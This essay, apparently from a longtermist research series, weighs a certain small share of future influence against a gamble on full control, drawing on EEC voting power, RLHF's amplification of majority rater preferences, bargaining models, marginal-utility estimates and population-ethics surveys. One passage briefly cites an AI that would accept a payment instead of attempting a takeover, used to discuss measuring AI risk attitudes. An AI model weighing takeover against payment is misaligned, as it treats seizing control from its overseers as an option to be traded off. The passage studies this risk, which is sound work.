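From 1958 to 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes (about 6%) in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community. Proposals from the European Commission needed 12 votes to pass. Germany, France and Italy had four votes each, and Belgium and the Netherlands had two each. Luxembourg's vote could change the result only if exactly 11 of the other votes were in favor. That was impossible because the other countries all had even numbers of votes, so Luxembourg had no formal power over these decisions.

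*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows how much Luxembourg's power depended on the voting rules and on whether it joined a bloc. When the Council acted without a Commission proposal, a decision needed the support of at least four of the six countries as well as enough votes. Germany, France and Italy had enough votes but needed a fourth country, which could be Luxembourg. Luxembourg could also gain power by voting as a bloc with Belgium and the Netherlands. If two of the three could decide how the bloc cast its five votes, Luxembourg's power rose from zero to 10% on the Shapley–Shubik index, which measures how often a member's vote would decide the outcome if members joined a coalition in random order.

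Under simple majority rule without bargaining, the returns curve is a step, with any share below half worth nothing and any share above half worth everything. The certain 10% is then worth 0, while a 20% chance of the whole is worth 0.20. A 20% chance of a 51% share is worth just as much. An altruist who already has 60% of the votes should not gamble, because they would gain nothing from having more and could lose everything.

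If the altruist doesn't know where the threshold is, V(s) is the probability that the threshold is at or below s. If every threshold from 0 to 100% is equally likely, V is linear. If the threshold is probably near 50%, V is S-shaped, and small shares are still worth very little.

A lottery can also make returns to a share linear. Newberry and Ord (2021) observe in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* that a group with more than half the votes is in effect a dictator under ordinary voting. They discuss an alternative called proportional chances voting, which gives each option a chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. An altruist with 10% of the votes then has at least a 10% chance of getting their way.

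Some common methods of training AI work more like majority rule than like a lottery. Developers often ask human raters which of two answers they prefer, and train a model to produce answers that raters would like while penalising it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove that if a fraction p of raters prefers an answer, the ideal result of this training gives it a probability proportional to p^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. (This assumes the original model found both answers equally likely.) Developers usually choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the training raises the raters' preferences to somewhere between the 10th and the 100th power. With β = 0.1, the results are:

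| Raters who prefer an answer | How often the trained model gives it |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 3 times in 10 billion |
| 20% | about once in a million |
| 40% | 1.7% |
| 45% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 98% |

An altruist who supplied a tenth of a model's raters to shape its values would have almost no influence on any question where the other raters disagreed with them. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) finds that if the original model favours one answer 99 to 1, training can even eliminate the minority's opinion altogether.

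This feature of training is avoidable. Slocum and colleagues split the penalty into two parts, one of which controls how varied the model's answers are. With the right setting, an answer that 20% of raters prefer appears 20% of the time. They got the best results from a setting between this one and the standard method, perhaps because some disagreement between raters is error, and filtering it out helps. Developers can make the curve closer to linear, but the model's answers may get somewhat worse.

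### Dividing resources and blending goals

The value of a share also depends on how an AI combines different values. Suppose it gives the altruist's values a weight of 10% and a linear rival's 90%, then maximises the weighted sum 0.1x + 0.9y, where x and y are the fractions of resources that go to the altruist and the rival. Each galaxy adds more to the sum if it goes to the rival, so the altruist gets none. If the AI instead maximises the product x^0.1 × y^0.9, the altruist gets 10%. Newberry and Ord similarly criticise weighted sums of moral theories, arguing that they tend to favour extreme options over compromises.

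An altruist gets much more from a weighted sum when the other side is satiable. If the other side's utility is 1 − e^(−100y), as in the bargaining example, the same 10% weight gets the altruist about 93% of the resources, because the AI stops giving the other side galaxies once more of them would hardly raise that side's utility.

In these cases the AI can still give some galaxies to one set of values and the rest to another. It might instead pursue a single mixed goal everywhere, so that every galaxy is a compromise. *No Easy Eutopia*, the essay before *Convergence and Compromise* in Forethought's series, uses a simple model to show why a mixed goal could be much worse. In this model, the value of a future is the product of N independent factors, each scored from 0 to 1. The factors might include how well society treats digital minds or which kinds of wellbeing it promotes. A low score on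 any one factor makes the future's value low, however high the other scores are.

If N is 5 and every score from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average future is worth about 0.03. A future worth just 0.034 is in the top quarter, and only one in a thousand is worth more than about 0.48.

Suppose that a share s of influence raises the expected score on every factor from 0.5 to 0.5 + 0.5s. A 10% share then raises the expected value of the future from 0.031 to 0.050. If we rescale value so that no influence counts as 0 and full influence as 1, V(0.10) is about 0.02 and V(0.50) is only about 0.21. The curve is strongly convex, and a 20% chance of full influence is worth about ten times as much as a certain 10% share.

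Strong optimisation could make a partial blend even worse. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021) proves that if an AI maximises a goal that includes only some of the things people value, and eventually settles into a stable state, it drives the things left out to their minimum. This is because they use resources that the AI could spend on the things in its goal. If an altruist gets four of the five factors into the goal and the fifth falls to zero, the product is also zero.

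But instead of blending, an AI that can divide resources could run a tenth of the galaxies entirely by the altruist's standards, with all five factors right, and leave the rest to others. That brings V(0.10) back up to 0.10. Mau's half-and-half universe worked the same way.

Some things can't be divided, such as a law that applies everywhere. Stein-Perlman suggested that when half the resources would do less than half the good, the AI could flip a coin and give everything to one side. With a weighted coin, a 10% share becomes a 10% chance of the whole, again worth 0.10. An altruist with a convex curve should welcome this, as long as the other side would honour the result.

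Neither method makes the curve concave. With linear rivals, the certain 10% is still worth only half as much as the 20% bet. Both methods also require an AI that is willing to divide or randomise. Stein-Perlman doubted that a superintelligence would devote large amounts of resources to several different values, since it would probably have little moral uncertainty left. Mau replied that developers who had solved alignment could align the AI with a suitably diverse group of people, or reward it directly for pluralism during training.

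## Evidence on whether limited resources satisfy people's values

An altruist with 10% of the influence might end up with 93% of the resources if everyone else is easy to satisfy, or with only 10% if everyone else wants as much as possible. No one has observed how people divide resources on the scale of galaxies, so the evidence about which case is closer to the truth comes from studies of wages, donations and hypothetical civilisations.

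### How fast the value of money falls

Economists often describe diminishing returns to money with a number, γ (gamma), which is the percentage by which the value of an extra dollar falls when someone's consumption rises by 1%. Returns are linear if γ is 0, and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility if γ is 1.

In *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, Chetty (2006) estimated γ from how much people work when their wages change. A 1% raise gives workers 1% more dollars per hour, but it also makes them richer, so each dollar is worth about γ% less to them. In the simplest case, people work more after a raise if γ is below 1 and less if it is above 1. If people quickly had all the goods they wanted, they would cut their hours sharply when wages rose, and they generally don't. Across 33 sets of estimates, Chetty found an average γ of 0.71, ranging from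 0.15 to 1.78. Working might also make consumption more valuable, which would hide some of the decline in the value of each dollar as people get richer. Allowing for the largest such effect consistent with the evidence raised the average only to 0.97.

These are strongly diminishing returns by everyday standards. With a γ of 0.71, someone who becomes ten times richer values an extra dollar about a fifth as much as before.

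It's much less clear what they imply about galaxies. An essay called *If the stars were given out today* uses an estimate of 20 billion reachable galaxies, which is more than two for each person alive. Suppose the Milky Way alone would let people consume a trillion times as much as they do now, and that γ stayed the same all the way up. We can then work out how much of the gain from having every reachable galaxy people would get from the Milky Way alone:

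| γ | Where the figure comes from | Part of the gain the Milky Way provides |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | Chetty's lowest estimate | almost none |
| 0.71 | Chetty's average | 0.1% |
| 0.97 | Chetty's average if work makes consumption more valuable | 35% |
| 1.78 | Chetty's highest estimate | over 99.9% |

Estimates of γ that all look reasonable for wages imply anything from almost no satisfaction to almost complete satisfaction. This is because utility has a ceiling if γ is above 1 and grows without limit otherwise, and Chetty's estimates include values both above and below 1.

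The altruist can do fairly well even if the majority wouldn't be content with the Milky Way. Take the earlier bargain in which both sides get nothing without a deal, and give the altruist 10% of the bargaining weight. If the majority's utility from a fraction y of the resources is y^(1−γ), the altruist gets

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − γ)).

This is about 28% of the resources if γ is 0.71 and 79% if it is 0.97. At Chetty's average, the certain 10% is therefore better than the 20% bet, though by much less than when the majority was very easy to satisfy. At Chetty's lowest estimate, the altruist gets only 12%, so the bet is better.

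γ may not be a single number, although everything above treats it as one. *Diminishing Marginal Utility Revisited* (Kimball, Reck and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2005 telephone survey that asked 278 Americans to make several kinds of hypothetical choice. One question was whether $1,000 would make a bigger difference to a family with the respondent's income than $4,000 would to a family with twice that income. Choosing the $1,000 implied a γ above 2. Other questions were about risky jobs, the timing of purchases, and gifts to grown-up children. The median γ ranged from 0.6 to 13.2, depending on the kind of choice.

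The curve was steepest for the gifts, but only 97 people were eligible for those questions. Helping one's own children is also very different from wanting as many flourishing lives as possible, because a parent can run out of useful things to buy for two children at a level of resources far below what a utilitarian could put to use.

Studies of investment and insurance also tend to give much higher estimates than studies of work. Chetty takes the gap as evidence that expected utility theory doesn't fully explain how people handle risk. If so, some of what looks like satiety in people's gambles is a dislike of risk. That dislike could still lead a majority to accept a compromise instead of a contest, but it wouldn't make them more willing to give up galaxies they already owned.

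### Whether people value larger numbers more

A majority might also care how many beings flourish in places it will never visit. In the best-known study on this question, by Desvousges and colleagues (1992), people were willing to pay roughly the same amount to help 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, according to the summary in *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022).

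Taken literally, this means that the last 198,000 birds were worth almost nothing to them. But each person considered only one number, and it's hard to know whether 20,000 birds is a lot without something to compare it with. They might have been naming the amount they usually give to a good cause. Someone bargaining over galaxies would see all the options together and could get advice about them, so this insensitivity might not last.

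In an experiment by Caviola and colleagues, 402 Americans compared pairs of happy civilisations that would each last for millions of years, one ten times the size of the other. The participants had to accept that there would be several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation. They answered on a scale from 1 (strongly prefer the smaller) to 7 (strongly prefer the larger), with 4 meaning no preference. Other participants compared unhappy civilisations, and both groups then compared civilisations whose members' lives were neither good nor bad overall.

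| Sizes compared | Happy | Neutral | Unhappy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or 10,000 | 5.12 | 4.65 | 3.04 |
| 1 million or 10 million | 4.33 | 3.98 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion or 10 billion | 3.71 | 3.48 | 2.32 |

By the last row, people slightly preferred having 9 billion fewer happy people. The median answer for the ideal size of a happy civilisation was 1.5 million people. If most people really feel this way, limited resources should satisfy them very easily.

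However, the ratings for neutral civilisations fall almost as steeply as the ratings for happy ones. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from a dislike of very large civilisations, rather than a feeling that happy lives matter less once there are many of them. Several participants mentioned crowding, even though they had agreed to assume there would be no overpopulation. The seven-point scale also doesn't measure how much people would give up for a larger population.

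In another of the experiments, participants compared 1,000 people at the highest possible level of happiness, 100, with a larger but less happy population. On average, those told to follow their intuition preferred 100,000 people at level 90, but not 100,000 at level 50. Ratings below 4 favoured the small population, and raising the number at level 50 from 100,000 to a billion barely changed the average rating, from 2.71 to 2.91.

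Participants told to think long and hard were more favourable to large populations. Their average rating for the billion people was 3.55, so they still leaned towards the 1,000. This is some evidence that reflection makes people care more about numbers, but participants were only instructed to think carefully during a short online survey, and years of thought might continue the trend or reverse it.

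In the unhappy column, people consistently preferred fewer unhappy people, and more strongly at larger sizes. A majority might therefore be content with a small part of the universe for its own use and still care a great deal about suffering in the rest. It would have little reason to object to an altruist who wanted to fill distant galaxies with happy beings, but it might refuse to sell those galaxies to anyone who would allow a lot of misery there.

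People also respond to proportions. In a study by Bartels that Caviola and colleagues describe, participants preferred saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 900, although the preference weakened on reflection. Humans could therefore feel insulted by a bargain that left them 0.01% of all resources, even if that were vastly more than they own today.

The results might depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. Stijn Bruers, who evaluated the paper for the Unjournal, had only weak confidence in another of its findings, that people think adding a happy person is about as good as adding an unhappy person is bad. He expected people's answers to vary with the set of populations they could choose from. Preferences about population size could vary in the same way.

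### What people say about space

*The Long-Term Future: An Attitude Survey*, done as research for MacAskill's planned book on longtermism, came closer to measuring views about the very distant future. Its 403 respondents, all college-educated Americans, first read a passage arguing that we should create as many wonderful lives as we can and eventually spread through the galaxy. They then said which of two equally happy civilisations they preferred. Both would last a million years, but one would have a billion people in every generation and the other ten billion. The average answer was 3.56 out of 7, again slightly in favour of the smaller civilisation, and 125 people had no preference.

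Of the 74 who strongly preferred the smaller civilisation, 25 said it would have more resources and 22 said it would be less crowded, although the question had ruled out resource depletion and overpopulation. So their answers don't show that they would see little value in extra happy lives if they accepted that those lives wouldn't deplete resources or cause crowding. Of the 34 who strongly preferred the larger civilisation, 23 gave the greater number of happy people as a reason.

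The same respondents were more positive about spreading to other solar systems, with an average of 4.71. The 75 who were strongly in favour mostly gave reasons such as discovery (35) and survival (28). Only one mentioned that more people would get to exist. This seems to me the most encouraging result in the survey for an altruist who hopes to trade, because neither surviving a disaster on Earth nor making discoveries requires billions of galaxies.

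But people can have views about resources they don't want for themselves. In a US poll reported in Vice's *Scientists Surveyed People About Space. The Comments Are Out of This World*, 69% of respondents wanted limits on how many satellites companies can launch. Similarly, someone who wants all distant stars left alone can't be satisfied with a small share of the universe. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* calls for studies that ask people directly about space colonisation.

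For now, people mostly argue about imagined markets. In the scenario *AI 2040*, everyone receives a share of space, and some people buy other people's galaxies. One reader doubted that people with little interest in their share would sell it, or could, since giving everyone about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe would flood the market with capital. *Contra AI 2040 on permanent inequality* objects to the arrangement itself because it could make today's wealth inequality permanent. Someone who shares that objection might want to forbid the trades that an altruist with a small share would rely on.

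### What happens when people get very rich

Billionaires are the closest example we have of people whose ordinary wants are already met. Forethought puts their total wealth at around $16 trillion, which would produce about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6% of that return. Within rich countries, the proportion people give has very little correlation with their wealth, and the correlation may even be negative.

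If extra private wealth were nearly worthless to billionaires, even a weak wish to help others should lead them to give away much more. Perhaps many of them don't have that wish. They might also plan to give later, value control of their companies, or want to stay ahead of other billionaires. The last explanation is the most worrying for an altruist, since such rivalry has no natural end. The figures measure donations rather than desires, so they don't show which explanation is right. A person with $10 billion is also much closer in wealth to the rest of us than to the owner of a galaxy, so billionaires' giving may be a poor guide to what people would do with resources on that scale.

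There is a more general problem with extrapolating from current behaviour. Suppose someone's utility is

ln(c) + g / 1,000,000,

where c is what they spend on themselves and g is what they spend on collecting galaxies, both measured in multiples of an ordinary income today. The first dollar spent on galaxies is worth only a millionth as much as the last dollar of an ordinary income. So they will spend everything on themselves until they are a million times richer, and a study of their choices before then would find a γ of exactly 1 and no sign of any interest in galaxies. But if they became a trillion times richer, they would spend 99.9999% of their money on galaxies.

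Even a very weak desire can therefore determine how almost all resources are used, provided its returns don't diminish. People might want more flourishing lives to exist, as the altruist does, or they might equally want their own lives to be longer. Surveys about whether people want to live forever have produced very different results, as a comment on *My hobby: running deranged surveys* points out, so we can't assume most people would be content with a fixed number of years.

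Reflection makes prediction even harder. Forethought compares people's current moral views to two walkers who set out from the same spot. Whatever their directions, they are still close together after ten metres, but they could be very far apart after 100 miles. People who agree today that health and prosperity are good may disagree about what to do with a galaxy once everyone is healthy and prosperous. Some may also decline to reflect, or ignore their conclusions if they don't like them.

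### What AI systems might want

AI systems could also be parties to the bargain, and we can at least question them now. In an informal poll on Opper's website, six AI models chose what to do with their own share of the universe in a hypothetical future. Four favoured pooling shares in a trust or holding a diversified index, and two preferred to consolidate their holdings locally. Gemini 3.5 Flash changed its answer during the exercise and ended up keeping most of its share as an index fund while selling the most distant galaxies.

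The models' cautious-sounding answers may just repeat the standard financial advice to spread investments. They don't show how much the models would give up for more certainty, or whether the models would act the same way with real resources.

A better test would offer a model many real choices with different stakes. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, Forethought urges companies to start by measuring how risk-averse their systems already are. Small stakes could be misleading, though. The AI that would accept $3.94 million instead of attempting a takeover would seem to have almost linear returns in a test with sums around $1,000. Conversely, the person with a hidden taste for galaxies would look satiable until the stakes were enormous.

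Developers can also change these attitudes deliberately, as *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* did. By measuring today's models, we would therefore learn more about how companies train AI than about the future systems that might bargain over galaxies.

### How confident an altruist needs to be

There is good evidence that people's returns diminish strongly at the scale of ordinary incomes, but very little about what they would want with a galaxy each, or after a long period of reflection. An altruist choosing between the certain 10% and the 20% bet doesn't necessarily need to resolve this. Suppose there is a probability q that the majority is as easily satisfied as in the best case and that the bargain works, so that the 10% share leads to 93% of the resources. Otherwise it leads to 10%. With linear values, the share is then worth

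0.93q + 0.10 × (1 − q),

which is greater than 0.20 if q is above about 12%.

I think the evidence on satiability alone would justify a probability higher than that. But q also depends on whether the altruist has any leverage and whether everyone keeps their promises, and studies of wages or imaginary civilisations provide no evidence about either. If bargaining could also leave the altruist with less than 10%, for example because of threats, q would have to be higher.

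## Whether value itself diminishes with scale

The altruist in these examples has linear values, so a small share of influence could do disproportionate good only through a bargain. But the altruist's own values might also be concave. Suppose there is no trade, and 10% of the influence leads to 10% of the resources. A certain 10% is still better than a 20% chance of controlling all the resources if using all of them well is less than five times as good as using a tenth of them well.

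### A gamble on a larger future

In the Existential Choices symposium, an online discussion on the EA Forum, MacAskill described a future he calls Common-sense Eutopia, in which a very large and very happy population lives in our solar system. War is over, nature on Earth has recovered, and society lasts for about five billion years, until the Sun exits its red giant phase. He offered a choice between this future for certain and a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a Common-sense Eutopia twenty times the size.

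If value increases linearly with size, the gamble is better because it has twice the expected size. MacAskill finds that hard to accept. He also thinks that if there is an upper limit to how good a future can be, Common-sense Eutopia is probably more than halfway to it, even though about 10^22 stars are within reach.

Merely refusing the gamble doesn't require a curve that steep. If we treat the larger future as the whole and the smaller one as a 5% share, refusing means V(0.05) is at least 0.10. If someone is exactly indifferent and their curve is concave, V(0.10) lies between about 0.15 and 0.20, so the 20% bet is still at least as good as the certain 10%.

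The example also doesn't isolate whether value diminishes with scale. People may dislike the 90% risk because extinction would kill everyone alive today, or because they dislike risk in general. A cleaner test is to compare the two futures as certainties and ask whether the larger one is less than ten times as good, but few people have a clear intuition about that.

An upper limit on value also has the strange effect of making an expected value maximiser *timid*, meaning that they will sometimes pass up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023, *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*). Once a future is worth 99.9% of the maximum, for example, no improvement could justify an extra 0.2% chance of losing everything.

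### The case for linear value

The main argument for linear value is that the worth of a life shouldn't depend on how many other lives there are. Philosophers call this *separability*. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2024) defines it using two populations, X and Y, and a third, Z, that exists either way. A view is separable if X and Z together are better than Y and Z together exactly when X is better than Y, so you can ignore Z when comparing X and Y.

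Diminishing value violates separability. Beckstead illustrates this with a story in which world leaders decide to build a system for deflecting asteroids, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a huge and very happy civilisation, in a region we can never reach, created life on Earth. If extra lives have diminishing value, the leaders now have less reason to build the system, because so much good has already happened. Most people would find it odd if astronomy or ancient history could affect the decision in this way.

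Separability and a few other assumptions, such as that it doesn't matter which particular people are well off, lead to an *additive* view, on which the value of a world is the sum of what each life contributes. Twice the resources can support twice as many equally good lives, so on this view returns are linear and the 20% bet is better.

Some people reject separability because they care about equality, or about how the parts of a civilisation fit together. The second concern can make returns increase instead of diminish, if a civilisation must be large to achieve certain things.

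### How a large world straightens the curve

Even someone who rejects separability might have to act as though value were linear. Let U(T) be the value of the total amount of good in the universe, T, and suppose U is smooth and concave. Most of that total is beyond our influence, and we can call this part B. If we add an amount x, value rises by U(B + x) − U(B). When x is small compared with B, this is usually very close to x multiplied by the slope of U at B. We can't change that slope, so adding twice as much good raises value by about twice as much.

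Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, applies this to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. Even if you value happy humans logarithmically, you should treat extra happy humans in this branch as having linear value, because the branches together contain an enormous number of happy humans and almost none of them depend on what you do. Hubinger considers the many-worlds interpretation settled, which many physicists would dispute, but the argument also works in any sufficiently large world.

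Forethought makes a similar point in *No Easy Eutopia*. A view can cap the total value of the universe and still hold that value rises roughly linearly with anything humanity could add, because humanity's contribution is such a small part of the total.

Tarsney and Thomas credit Shulman with sketching the argument in 2014, and prove versions of it for several views. The simplest is average utilitarianism, which ranks worlds by the average wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. If a background population of size Z has average wellbeing c, adding n lives with wellbeing w raises the average by

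n(w − c) / (Z + n).

When Z is much larger than n, this is nearly proportional to n. Average utilitarianism then agrees with a view that adds up how far each new life's wellbeing exceeds c. Tarsney and Thomas prove the same for views that multiply average wellbeing by a concave, bounded function of population size. Several egalitarian views also become additive, though they give extra weight to worse-off people.

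These results require a finite world and a background that our choices don't affect. How large the background must be depends on the populations you are comparing. One exception is a view that multiplies the wellbeing of the kth worst-off person by β^k, where β is less than 1. With a large enough background, that view implies that adding one life slightly worse than the best existing ones can do more harm than any number of even better lives could make up for. Tarsney and Thomas say this "seems crazy".

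Here is what the background does to the running example. Assume that the number of good lives the altruist can create is proportional to their share, that everyone else's resources make no difference, and that the new lives are all equally good and better than the background average:

| Background population, compared with what full influence could create | V(0.10) if value is the logarithm of population | V(0.10) if value is average wellbeing |
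|---|---|---|
| Earth's past mammals only | 0.97 | almost 1 |
| 1% | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 10% | 0.29 | 0.55 |
| Equal | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 10 times | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 100 times | 0.10 | 0.10 |

A 20% chance of full influence is better than a guaranteed 10% of influence once the background value is more than about 28% of what full influence could create, on the logarithmic view, or more than 80%, on the average view. A background about as large as what full influence could create therefore favors the bet on either view.

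It is much less clear that such a background exists. Tarsney and Thomas conservatively estimate that at least 6.6 × 10^17 mammals have lived since the extinction of the dinosaurs. That is tens of millions of times the number of people alive today, but tiny compared with the 10^52 lives that Bostrom estimates a civilisation spread across space might support. The background is large enough only if there are other populous civilisations, whose existence Tarsney and Thomas describe as entirely speculative. If there are many, we should expect almost all of them to be out of reach, because the universe is at least 154 times as large as the part we could ever reach.

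A background of intermediate size can still change what average utilitarians should do. In one of Tarsney and Thomas's examples, there is a 50% risk of a catastrophe that would prevent 10^17 future lives, each twice as good as the lives of the 10 billion people alive now. With no background, an average utilitarian should accept a 2% loss of wellbeing for everyone alive only if this reduces the risk by at least one percentage point. If there are 10^13 background lives with an average wellbeing of zero, a reduction of about five in a million is enough. If there are 10^20, one in a billion is enough, the same threshold as on the additive view.

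Average utilitarians might not need a background. MacAskill points out that they could spend all the resources on one person whose wellbeing kept rising in proportion to the amount spent. Average wellbeing would also rise linearly, since the number of people would stay the same.

### Caring about one region, or about variety

An altruist could avoid the large-world argument by caring only about what happens in our part of the universe. Hubinger thinks caring about the number of happy humans per universe is as strange as caring about the number per acre. Tarsney and Thomas discuss a more principled version, in which altruists consider only the people in their *causal future*, the region their actions could in principle affect. Views like this make the background irrelevant to the altruist's choice, but an altruist who adopts one gives up the idea that we have reason to make the world as a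 whole better.

They can also lead people who agree about everything to work against each other. In an example from Tarsney and Thomas, two people both want to maximise average wellbeing in their own causal futures. The first chooses whether to create someone with wellbeing 0, who will be dead when the second person chooses, or someone with wellbeing −1, who will still be alive then. The second then chooses whether to create three people with wellbeing 5 or one person with wellbeing 6.

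If the earlier life is over, the second person will create the one person with wellbeing 6, which makes the overall average 3. If someone with wellbeing −1 is still alive, the second person prefers to dilute that bad life with three good ones, which makes the average 3.5. So the first person deliberately creates the bad life, even though both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three good ones.

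Value might also grow more slowly than scale if variety matters. Many people would see little point in running a second, identical simulation of a happy life on the computer next to the first. If experiences count for less when they repeat earlier ones, a very large civilisation might run out of new experiences worth having. In response to Hubinger's argument, Wei Dai, who writes about decision theory and AI risk, suggested that we might care about variety within our own branch, in which case the existence of other branches wouldn't make returns linear. Hubinger replied that being in another branch shouldn't count differently from being far away. He also thought that it would be easier to make lives different from one another if they were all in one place, so a concern for variety might even lead to increasing returns locally.

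A simple model shows when variety would matter. Suppose there are K valuable kinds of life, only the first life of each kind adds any value, and each new life is equally likely to be of any kind. If full influence would create n lives, the expected value of a share s is proportional to

1 − e^(−sn/K).

Lives elsewhere reduce the value of every share by the same factor, because some kinds of life already exist, but they don't change the shape of this curve. The large-world argument fails here because the slope of an exponential curve falls at the same percentage rate everywhere. The certain 10% is still better than the 20% bet if n is more than about 1.8 times K. But if a hundred civilisations of that size already existed elsewhere, they would have produced practically every valuable kind of life, leaving the altruist almost nothing to add.

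The model is also too pessimistic about large civilisations. A civilisation that planned ahead could make each new life different, and returns would then stay linear until it ran out of new kinds of life.

### When altruists elsewhere make the same choice

In the large-world argument, everything beyond our reach is fixed. But if the universe contains many altruists who reason as you do, their choices will tend to match yours. You might then think of yourself as choosing for all of them, and together they could affect a large part of the total. Hubinger considers this the main way his argument could fail, but thinks choices on very different versions of Earth match too weakly to change the conclusion.

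Even a strong match doesn't automatically justify caution. In *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* (2019), Dai imagines a powerful being who offers the same choice in every quantum branch. It will destroy the universe either if the trillionth digit of pi equals the trillionth digit of e, or if a quantum device generates a zero when asked for a random digit. As far as we can tell, each option carries a 10% risk. But the digits of pi and e are the same in every branch, so the first option destroys either all the branches or none, while the second destroys about a tenth of them. Dai prefers the second and asks how much more risk we should accept to avoid the first. If value is the square root of the share of branches that survive, we should accept a risk of up to 19%, since √0.81 = 0.9, which is the expected value of the first option.

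The same distinction can change which option is better in the running example. Suppose altruists in every branch face this choice and all choose alike. If they all take the certain 10%, they get 10% of the total. If they all take the bet, and its outcome depends on luck that varies between branches, about a fifth of them win everything in their branch. Together they then get about 20% of the total with almost no risk, so the bet is better however concave their values are.

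If the bet depends on a fact that all the branches share, it has the same outcome in every branch, and concave values can favour caution. *Six AI Risk/Strategy Ideas* includes among such risks the possibility that AI safety requires very difficult global coordination. If coordination wasn't especially hard but failed for idiosyncratic reasons, the failure is closer to luck that varies between branches. Even when the outcome is shared, an altruist who values population logarithmically should prefer the certain 10% only if all the matching altruists together could create more than about 3.5 times as much as everything else contains.

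### Not knowing how large the world is

Uncertainty about the size of the world is a more serious problem for the large-world argument. Suppose again that value is the logarithm of the number of lives. If the only other lives are those of past mammals, creating 10^52 lives adds about 79 units of value. If other civilisations already contain a hundred times as many lives as we could create, it adds only 0.01 units. So an altruist who maximises expected value should care mostly about the possibility that the world is small, even if it's unlikely.

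The certain 10% is better than the 20% bet if the small world's probability is above about 1 in 60,000. For an average utilitarian, the threshold is about 1 in 800. If the larger world is even bigger, the threshold is lower, because what we do there matters less.

Someone with a steeply concave curve would therefore have to be almost certain that the world is large before treating value as linear. Being 99.9% confident in the many-worlds interpretation isn't enough if we could be alone in the case where it's false. The argument is safer for someone whose curve bends only at enormous populations. If value is almost linear up to 10^60 lives, for example, the bet is better whether or not anyone else exists.

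### Limits on the difference humanity makes

Forethought distinguishes views that cap the value of the whole universe from views that cap the value of the difference humanity makes to it. On the second kind of view, the altruist can ignore value elsewhere in the universe, so a large universe doesn't make value any closer to linear in the size of that difference.

Suppose x star systems full of flourishing people add a value of x / (1 + x), so that one system provides half of the maximum value. A tenth of 10^22 systems is then practically as good as all of them, and a guaranteed tenth is worth almost five times as much as a 20% chance of getting them all. One star system for certain would be better than any bet on the whole universe with less than a 50% chance of success. An altruist with this view should focus on making it likely that their values get some share, and hardly care how large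 it is.

The drawback is that the value of a life depends on who brought it about. If humans had already settled many galaxies, they would have to consider another happy planet almost worthless when they settled it themselves, but not when aliens settled it. (Someone could also care about their own difference as an attitude to risk, which is a separate idea from a limit on how good outcomes are.)

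### Adding up the good and the bad

A bounded view also has to combine good things with bad ones, and *No Easy Eutopia* considers two ways to do this. *Separate aggregation* applies the limit to the goods and the bads separately, then subtracts the limited bads from the limited goods. *Joint aggregation* subtracts the bads from the goods first, then applies the limit to the result.

With separate aggregation, a tiny proportion of bads can eliminate much of the value of a huge future. Suppose that all but one of 10^22 star systems are flourishing, and that the exception is as bad as each of the others is good. If we apply x / (1 + x) to the goods and the bads separately, where x is the number of star systems, the goods are worth almost 1 and the bads subtract 0.5. One part in 10^22 of the resources therefore eliminates about half the value of the future.

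An altruist with this view has to worry about what everyone else does with the other 90%. Suppose other people would create enough suffering to reach the limit on bads, even if the altruist had a 10% share. Full influence would provide all the goods and prevent all the bads, while the 10% share would provide only the goods. If both limits are equally far from zero, V(0.10) is 0.5 and the certain share is better. If the limit on bads is more than four times as far from zero as the limit on goods, V(0.10) falls below 0.20 and the bet is better. But if the altruist could use the 10% share to persuade others to prevent the suffering, V(0.10) would be close to 1.

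Badness might have no limit. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical that it has one, since extra years of bad life don't seem to become less bad. But if only goods have a limit, population growth alone can make a good world bad. In *On Theory X and What Matters Most*, Beard and Kaczmarek imagine a population in which almost everyone has an excellent life and a tiny minority has a bad one. If you keep adding groups with exactly the same mix of lives, the added good lives eventually contribute almost nothing while the added bad ones count in full, and the population becomes very bad overall. They consider this absurd, as did the philosopher Derek Parfit in a similar case that compared one crowded century with billions of centuries.

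Returns to a share are also closer to linear if badness has no limit. Suppose other people's resources would produce bads eight times as large as the limit on goods, and a 10% share would prevent a tenth of them. The certain 10% and the 20% bet are then equally good. With more suffering than that, the bet is better, because preventing suffering matters more than creating goods.

Joint aggregation avoids the problem of the single bad star system, since 10^22 − 1 is practically the same as 10^22. But it has another problem, which Forethought calls scale-tipping. In a universe with 10^30 good star systems and 10^30 equally bad ones, the total is zero. Adding a billion good systems, a negligible fraction of what exists, would take the universe from neutral almost to the best possible value, and adding a billion bad ones instead would take it almost to the worst.

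If this kind of limit applies to the difference humanity makes, the returns curve is close to a step, as it was under majority voting. Suppose the altruist uses a 10% share entirely for good, and other people use a fraction m of the remaining 90% for things that are equally bad. If m is less than about 11%, the goods outweigh the bads by a vast number of star systems, and V(0.10) is close to 1. If m is even slightly higher, V(0.10) is close to zero and the altruist should take the bet.

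The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed a view that avoids scale-tipping by multiplying average wellbeing by a concave function of population size. In the balanced universe, a billion extra good systems would barely change the average. However, Tarsney and Thomas show that this view is nearly linear when the background population is large, so it would support caution only if the altruist applied it to humanity's own contribution or gave enough weight to the possibility that we are alone.

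## One altruist among many: small bets and correlated bets

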